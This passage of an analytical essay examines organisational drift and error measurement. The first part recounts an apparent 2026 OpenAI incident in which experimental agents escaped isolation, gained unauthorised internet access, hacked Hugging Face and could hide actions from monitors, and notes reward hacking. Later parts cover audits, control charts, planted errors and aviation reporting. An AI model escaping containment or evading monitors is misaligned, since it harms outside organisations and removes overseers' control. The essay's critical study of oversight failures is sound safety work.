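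Similar complaints date back at least two years. In 2024 three anonymous employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet GPT-4o's launch date (Ayag, *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*). OpenAI denied cutting corners. David Robinson, who led work on the safety reports that accompanied its products, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in an essay that the company lurched from one launch to the next without taking enough care (summarised in Moskovsky Komsomolets, *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ*, 2026).

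These accounts show that some staff felt rushed, but they do not explain the decision of 27 June. The emails concerned monitoring in general, and nobody has published evidence that the on-call staff were thinking about a deadline. The model mainly responsible for the intrusion had no release date, but GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same evaluations, and poor monitoring of tests would have affected both.

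Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped to investigate the incident. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The employees called this a pretext for punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but even justified dismissals could have that effect. The early warnings in this case came from people who looked into what they saw, and OpenAI needs such people to keep speaking up.

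### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI stopped all use and training of the experimental model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also reports the staff move. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said that a quarter of the company's product engineers had moved to security, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

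In the most relevant reform, OpenAI now requires programs to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever the models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also writing rules on who must be told about misbehaving agents, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

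OpenAI's new rule requires on-call staff to have a reason to let a run continue. On 27 June they seem to have thought they needed a reason to stop it. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden before Challenger's launch, and lost the argument partly because they had to prove that the joint would fail. On paper, OpenAI's reform is double-loop learning, because it changes the rule for stopping. Whether it works in practice depends on whether a tired engineer feels free to interrupt an expensive experiment at night, knowing that most alerts turn out to be harmless.

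OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the comparison favours the monitors because engineers had improved them using examples from this incident. The claim also covers only detection, and the alert of 27 June had already come two weeks before the intrusion, so a better monitor would have helped only if the people it alerted had interpreted the evidence differently.

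In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It used teams of agents to attack its defences, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

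### Testing the four mechanisms

In September 2026 Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argued that AI companies may drift towards failure however well-intentioned their staff are. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and believe that all four are at work in AI companies:

- production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle
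- false assurance from prior success, when people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety
- structural secrecy
- the erosion of independent oversight, as regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate.

Their historical cases are Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Before the meltdown, operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling small faults informally, so useful information never reached people who could act on it. At Boeing, employees carried out much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

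OpenAI's record supports structural secrecy most strongly. One team saw the unauthorised access, on-call staff traced the June alert, and the leaders who approved the July response did not know what either had found. The evidence of production pressure comes mostly from anonymous employees and does not link a deadline to any decision in May, June or July.

There is much less evidence for false assurance. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, engineers and managers repeatedly reviewed the same damage and accepted more of it each time. At OpenAI, different people saw different warnings over a few weeks, and the leaders had never heard of the message board, so they could not have grown used to it. Responders took the compromised service offline on 5 July, the day they found it. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident in their discussion of false assurance, but it shows only that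 the agents could escape, not that anyone at OpenAI had inferred safety from earlier escapes.

Normalisation may have happened less visibly, with staff treating the agents' behaviour as a familiar problem. OpenAI had studied reward hacking for a decade and described it as a long-standing problem in all leading models. A responder who expects agents to cheat may see a message board as just another example of cheating. If the on-call staff reasoned this way in June, they treated a new danger as an old and accepted one, but OpenAI has not published their reasoning.

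There was little independent oversight to erode. European law requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. The main model in this incident never reached the market. METR came in after the incident, at OpenAI's invitation.

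### Choosing only disasters

Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. Such cases can show how a mechanism works, but not how much danger it adds. Suppose one company in 100 has a disaster, and every company that does shows all four mechanisms. If 90 percent of the other companies show them too, the risk for a company with all four is

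0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.90),

or about 1.1 percent, hardly more than average. If only 10 percent of the others show them, the risk is about 9 percent. Three disasters cannot tell us which figure is closer to the truth.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases do not show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry it examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. This suggests that the pattern is real, but also that many organisations drift for years without a catastrophe.

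They concede that the evidence from AI companies could reflect learning instead of drift, and propose comparing the dates of every revision to a company's safety policies with the dates of other events. A company that is learning should change its rules in response to new safety information, while one that is drifting should loosen them when competitors advance. OpenAI's tightening in August clearly followed safety information, which suggests learning, but one change after a worldwide scandal is weak evidence. Nobody has yet done the comparison for a whole set of policies.

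### Could anyone have known?

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it said they "should have", thereby admitting a failure rather than only a missed opportunity.

The company's point about hindsight is partly fair. Staff who run hacking tests presumably see many alarming alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many similar ones turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the alert of 27 June would have stood out much less at the time than it does in a timeline leading to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody could have known on that day that the agents would attack a company, let alone which one.

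OpenAI had already decided that these agents should be isolated, and its on-call staff knew on 27 June that the isolation had failed. Work continued even though people knew enough at the time to see that the company's own limit had been breached. Staff can fairly argue that the intrusion was foreseeable only in hindsight, but that is a poor defence for failing to tell the leaders about the message board, which didn't require predicting an attack.

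A court may have to decide a similar question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports his argument that the attack was foreseeable because the company knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough supervision. Altman called the incident a complete mistake but rejected Bonta's description of it. He defended releasing models step by step, arguing that some risks appear only in real use, but this has little bearing on a model the company never intended to release.

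### Did correction still work?

OpenAI can reasonably reply that it did correct itself. It disclosed its role a day after discovering it, published an embarrassing timeline, and delayed its own research, which was a considerable sacrifice. The Post Office fought for years to avoid comparable disclosures about Horizon.

The publication was only partly voluntary, though. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, and *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing public pressure within days of the announcement. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives OpenAI some credit for speed but says it probably could not have kept the incident quiet.

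A pause after a public failure is also weak evidence about drift. NASA paused after Challenger too, but its reforms did not last. It matters more whether an organisation responds to a small warning before anyone outside is hurt.

The September pause is therefore stronger evidence in OpenAI's favour than the August one. Around 26 May, staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, but work continued. In September, the company stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and pausing will be harder when attention has faded and a release is due.

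On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, the four organisations will mostly examine the models, their training and the monitors. Apollo will also see records of interventions, which might show whether staff who receive a serious alert now pause the work.

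## Measuring whether errors are still being found

Apollo may find its records of interventions at OpenAI hard to interpret. If interventions become rarer, the agents may be misbehaving less, or the monitors and staff may be missing more misbehaviour. Any organisation that counts reported errors has the same difficulty.

Staff at American charter airlines can report safety problems through a voluntary programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) records a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June, and lists possible causes including the end of winter weather, safer flying and lower participation. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* presents the lower volume as encouraging but says the foundation will watch for "Reporting Fatigue". The two documents give 1,072 reports for the first half of the year and 2,079 for the whole year, so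 the second half averaged about 168 a month. Reports evidently picked up again after June, which fits the seasonal explanation best, but these figures don't measure how many problems went unreported.

The number of anomalies that NASA staff reported on shuttle missions declined before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters, according to research by Dillon and colleagues described in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). The counts probably fell because staff had come to see familiar anomalies as normal, not because engineers had fixed them.

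### Ninety errors out of five thousand

Suppose an agency uses an automated system to decide 100,000 claims a month and gets 5 percent of them, or 5,000, wrong. If 2 percent of those 5,000 people appeal and 90 percent of those appeals succeed, the agency learns of 90 errors. It could then report an error rate of 0.09 percent, when the true rate is more than 50 times higher.

As with the steady revert rate at He's software company, the count could also stay at 90 while the decisions got worse.

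A random audit avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone complaining. Auditors draw 400 of the month's decisions at random and check each against outside evidence, such as pay records from the employer. They would expect to find about 20 errors, which gives an estimate of 5 percent. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points either way. This margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of decisions, so 400 files would tell an agency with a million claims just as much.

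Michigan's review of its machine-only fraud findings worked in a similar way, although staff checked every case instead of a sample.

### How an audit can go wrong

Checking decisions against outside evidence matters more than rechecking the arithmetic. Auditors who had recalculated Robodebt's debts from the tax office's annual figures would have found nearly all of them correct. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of workers who make radioactive drugs, also warns that audits may have blind spots because they do not compare the written procedure with what people do. The workers in the study had added their own steps to the official procedure, such as cutting grooves in certain vials.

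Missing replies can also make an audit misleading. Suppose auditors sample 400 claimants, cannot get evidence on 80 of them, and find 16 errors among the other 320. The error rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 4 percent, if all 80 decisions were right, to 24 percent, if all were wrong. Auditors should publish that full range rather than just the 5 percent rate among the 320, because people who have moved house or fallen ill are hard to reach and their cases are also easy for an agency to get wrong.

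Managers who want a good audit result can leave difficult kinds of claim out of the sample or persuade auditors to reclassify an error as a "documentation issue". Someone outside the claims division should therefore draw the sample and define what counts as an error before the audit begins.

Even an honest audit will usually miss a rare fault. If a bug affects 14 of Horizon's 12,000 branches, an auditor who checks 400 branches at random has a 38 percent chance of checking at least one affected branch. An organisation therefore still needs people to report the faults they see.

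### How slowly drift appears

Audit results vary by chance from month to month, so the agency needs a rule for when to worry. The usual tool is the control chart, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. With an error rate of 5 percent, an audit of 400 decisions finds 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A common rule is to treat a result as a warning if it is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 34 errors or more. If the underlying error rate has not changed, a monthly audit will find that many about once in 40 years.

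Suppose the true error rate rises to 7 percent. Each audit now finds 28 errors on average and has only a 14 percent chance of finding the 34 needed to trigger an alarm. The agency will therefore wait about seven months on average, and during that time the machine will make about 14,000 more wrong decisions than it would have at the old rate.

The chart is slow because it judges each month alone and ignores a run of moderately bad months. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding them up in a cumulative-sum chart. The agency picks a reference value about halfway between the normal and the worrying result, here 24 errors. Each month it adds the number of errors found, x, subtracts 24, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

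S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 24).

It raises the alarm when S reaches 13. Four months at the higher error rate might look like this.

| Month | Errors found | Difference from 24 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 29 | +5 | 7 |
| 3 | 27 | +3 | 10 |
| 4 | 31 | +7 | 17 |

No single month reaches 34, but the running total passes 13 in the fourth month. This chart takes about four months on average to detect the rise instead of seven, and false alarms are about as rare as before. Lowering the threshold from 13 to 9 would reduce the average to about three months but cause a false alarm roughly every ten years. The agency could also keep the simpler chart and audit 1,600 files a month, which would usually reveal the rise within two months.

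Too many false alarms would defeat the purpose of the warnings. The review by Sedlar and colleagues cites research on railways where drivers on some journeys pass one cautionary signal after another without ever reaching a clear one, so the signals have lost much of their value to those drivers.

An agency can also make a control chart ineffective without altering the data, by recalculating the "normal" error rate every January from the previous year's audits. The error rate can then rise by half a point a year, from 5 to 7 percent in four years, and seldom cause an alarm. NASA's standard for O-ring damage shifted in this way, as each damaged ring became part of the experience used to judge later damage. Keeping the chart's original baseline lets staff see the limit, which, in Rasmussen's model, people usually discover by crossing it.

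### Planting errors to see who finds them

Audits measure how often the final decisions are wrong. An organisation can test whether the people who check decisions are still paying attention by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

Airports have for years measured whether baggage screeners still notice threats. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts an X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag. The software immediately notifies a screener who reports the weapon that the threat was false, and it records a miss if she lets the bag through. Airports typically add these images to between 1 and 4 percent of bags.

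Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took between 2015 and 2019. They first tested how far a screener's score reflected her ability rather than luck in which images she saw, by splitting each screener's tests into two random halves and comparing the scores. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that real differences between screeners accounted for 70 percent of the variation in their scores.

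Reliability improves with more images. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

and the airport's data followed this formula closely. A reliability of 0.8, which Buser and colleagues recommend as a minimum before scores have consequences for staff, would take about 170 images. A reliability of 0.9 would take about 390.

They then tested whether screeners' scores on planted images predicted success against real threats. The airport regularly sends people through security with prohibited items, and in 1,184 of these covert tests the screeners found 79 percent of the items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 46 percent better odds of passing. For a typical screener, that would mean finding about 85 percent of the items instead of 79. This is good evidence that planted images measure the ability to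 find real threats, though it comes from one airport, and an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found this link in one data set but not in another.

The images were easier to find than real weapons, so a screener who catches 90 percent of them will probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. In earlier research, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Average scores at the airport also rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they recognised images they had seen before. By the end, so many screeners scored near the maximum that an airport would have needed to show each screener 189 images, instead of 93, for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7.

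An organisation can make its own test easier. *Threat Image Projection*, a product sheet from the manufacturer Rapiscan, explains that a supervisor can change how often images appear, which kinds of threat they contain and which library they come from. A manager who wanted better scores could choose easier images. Britain has a partial safeguard, because an outside company creates and manages the images for its national programme, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

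A benefits agency could estimate how many of the machine's errors its officers miss by planting invented claims in their queues, each with a wrong decision by the machine and a payslip that contradicts it. Suppose that in one month the officers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, or 60%, and also catch 120 real ones. If the real errors were as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 200 of them and the officers missed about 80, or more if the planted errors were easier to spot.

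### Overrides and reversals

Most agencies already have a figure for the share of the machine's decisions that officers override, but it is almost impossible to interpret on its own. In the earlier example, an officer reviewed 1,000 decisions by a poor program. Her overrides could fall from 190 to 78 either because the program had improved or because she had stopped looking carefully.

| | At first | Program improves | Officer tires |
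|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions that she corrects | 150 | 30 | 50 |
| Right decisions that she overturns | 40 | 48 | 28 |
| Total overrides | 190 | 78 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 90 | 58 | 178 |

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. To measure it, an agency needs to know how often officers override wrong decisions and how often they override right ones, which it can learn from audited or planted cases. The Allegheny researchers could compare the two rates because they had recalculated the faulty scores. A single target for overrides does harm because officers will easily meet it by overturning a few decisions at random or approving a few they doubt.

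The share of appealed decisions that are reversed leaves out errors that nobody appeals, and an agency can lower it by conceding strong cases before anyone rules on them. The Australian government tried this when it recalculated Masterton's debt as zero. What the reversals have in common is more useful than how many there are. If a dozen unrelated people win on the same argument, the rule is probably wrong, even if most appeals fail.

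### Timing the corrections

To learn whether errors are corrected, a researcher has to follow individual challenges and see whether they lead to a decision and a change, because counting errors does not show whether anyone acts on them. Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank, which record resources such as research and infrastructure, and concluded that they leave how correction works "largely unmeasured".

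An agency can measure its correction lag from its own records. For each confirmed fault, it notes when the first evidence arrived, when somebody with authority learned of it, when the faulty practice stopped and when the people affected got their money. The correction lag is the time between the first evidence and the end of the faulty practice. The second date shows how much of that time passed before anybody with authority knew.

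The average lag for corrected faults omits the worst cases, the faults that are still open. If an agency fixes five faults in 30 days each and leaves five others open for more than a year, its average is 30 days, so it should also publish the number and age of its open faults. Staff can also make the lag look shorter by measuring it from the date a manager "confirms" a fault, or by closing the record before the fault is fixed. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center closed the O-ring problem five days before Challenger's launch, and Fujitsu filed a known software error under "General in Procedure". An auditor can detect both practices by comparing a sample of records with the original complaints.

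### Asking staff and claimants

Many organisations survey their "safety climate", which is what employees believe about how seriously managers take safety. These surveys can reveal fear that does not appear in logs, but few of the questionnaires have a proven link to an organisation's accident record. People who rate their workplace's safety highly tend to report fewer accidents of their own, but when the same people supply both answers, their cheerfulness or caution can produce the link. Managers can also raise the score by holding the survey just after a training day, and employees who are afraid to report problems may hide that fear in the survey.

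An agency could hire an outside firm to ask a random sample of staff whether they saw a decision last month that they believed was wrong, and whether they reported it. Suppose reported errors halve over a year, and the share of noticed errors that staff say they report also halves, from 50 to 25 percent. Then staff are noticing as many errors as before but reporting fewer of them. They may still be missing errors they would once have noticed, which only an audit or planted errors would reveal.

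The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed a NASA survey of aviation safety. They noted that sample surveys were uncommon in aviation but that other federal agencies had long used them successfully. One such survey, the National Crime Victimization Survey, asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them to the police. An agency could similarly ask randomly chosen claimants about mistakes, including people who never appealed.

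Claimants may notice problems that staff no longer notice. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* makes this argument about hospitals and proposes using patients' accounts to detect drift towards unsafe care. Unlike staff, patients have not had years to get used to skipped checks. But they may not know that a check exists, so their accounts are more useful for detecting missed medicines and unanswered calls than technical faults.

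### What 33 studies of normalised deviance measured

The instruments described so far measure errors and people's responses to them. Research on the normalisation of deviance has hardly begun to measure drift directly. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and kept 33 studies of high-risk industries. They labelled 13 as conceptual articles and none as quantitative. Most of the other 20 were case studies, analyses of accident reports or legal claims, or interviews. The few studies that collected new data from workers mostly had fewer than 30 participants.

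The review identifies seven recurring factors, among them production pressure, leadership and the absence of bad consequences. One researcher did the coding, and nobody has tested the resulting model. Sedlar and colleagues say the field needs experiments and primary data. They suggest giving workers invented scenarios and varying one factor at a time.

Barkett and colleagues cited the review as evidence that these dynamics appear in every industry examined. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reviewers searched for papers that already used terms such as "normalization of deviance" and so were unlikely to find an industry without it. The review shows that safety researchers in many fields find the idea useful, but it doesn't measure how common drift is or how fast it happens.

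A more promising measure is how often people skip a required step on ordinary days. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes using several years of medical records to find out whether a "deviation" that investigators blame for an accident was rare or routine. A benefits agency could use its computer logs to measure how often officers open the payslip before approving a decision. If the share falls from 90 to 55 percent in a year, officers are skipping the check more often, even if nobody has complained. Officers who know about the measure can open the payslip without reading it, so the agency should compare the result with how many planted errors they catch.

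### Reporting without punishment

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes this as the origin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

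The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system but asked NASA to run it because it recognised that its own power to punish would discourage people from using it, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days may still receive a formal finding against him, but no fine or licence suspension. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this protection applies only if he acted inadvertently, the event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA had not found him in violation in the previous five years.

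Two ASRS analysts look at every report within five working days. They can telephone the reporter with questions, but afterwards they remove everything that identifies the reporter and destroy the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, though ASRS cannot order a correction. In 2023, for example, an alert reported that two official charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and an FAA office agreed to have them corrected.

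ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. However, the reports cannot be used to calculate an accident or error rate. The number of reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but this does not mean each flight was safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic.

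People also differ in whether and why they report. The FAA notes that some have never heard of the system, some think an event too minor to mention, and some report mainly to reduce their own blame. Reports can also be inaccurate, since even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* therefore treats reports as a complement to statistical monitoring, useful for explaining why a person made a mistake. They can also uncover a rare fault that an audit of 400 files would probably miss.

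A benefits agency could let an officer who realised she had approved a wrong debt report it to a body outside her department without risking her job. That body could then combine her report with others. Robodebt's compliance officers did report what they saw, but to managers who were committed to the scheme.

### Investigators and the new AI rules

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board discovered the earlier near miss at Dulles. The board investigates accidents independently of the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings. Barkett and colleagues recommend an equivalent for AI, together with an anonymous, no-fault reporting system modelled on ASRS. They also want companies to record safety objections formally and answer them in writing. The number of unanswered objections would then be another useful measure.

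Independent investigators can reconstruct what an organisation knew and when, so they can measure how long it took to correct a mistake even if it would prefer to hide the delay. But they usually arrive after the harm has occurred, they depend on the records that survive, and the board can only recommend changes. An investigator of AI systems would need a right of access to logs and staff, whereas METR worked at OpenAI by invitation.

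Lawmakers have begun to require some reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who assess or manage such risks. The largest developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on the response. Europe's general whistleblower law was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

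These rules require companies to report a few serious events, while ASRS invites individuals to report thousands of small ones. A company has to recognise an incident before it can report it, and OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access in May but did not tell the leaders who later needed to know. California's law does not apply to a benefits agency that wrongly accuses people of fraud.

### A minimal set for one agency

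Five measures could be enough for an agency that decides 100,000 claims a month. The hours below are assumptions, except the half hour per protected report. That figure comes from NASA's estimate for ASRS of 50,000 hours a year for 100,000 reports (General Aviation News, 2025).

| Measure | Each month | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit against outside evidence | 400 decisions, 2 hours each | 800 |
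| Planted errors | 100 files, 75 minutes each | 125 |
| Overrides, reversals and open faults | Analysis of existing records | 40 |
| Survey of staff | 100 people, 15 minutes each | 25 |
| Protected reports | 40 reports, 30 minutes each | 20 |
| Total | | 1,010 |

At £40 an hour, this would cost about £40,000 a month, or 40p per decision. The audit accounts for four fifths of the cost, but it is the measure to keep if money runs short, because it is the only one that can be used to estimate how many decisions are wrong. Planted errors are the next priority, because an audit may show that wrong decisions are getting through but not whether officers are still trying to catch them.

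The agency should decide in advance what it must do when each alarm goes off. For example, if the cumulative-sum chart reaches 13, the machine could stop issuing new debts until a named official outside the claims division has seen the evidence and given written reasons for restarting it. Without such a rule, the managers who rely on the machine will decide whether to act on the alarm.

Small agencies pay much more per decision to measure errors with the same precision. An agency that decides 5,000 claims a month would still need to audit 400 of them, which would cost £6.40 per claim decided. It could audit 400 every three months instead, but it would then take about a year on average to notice a rise in the error rate from 5 to 7 percent.
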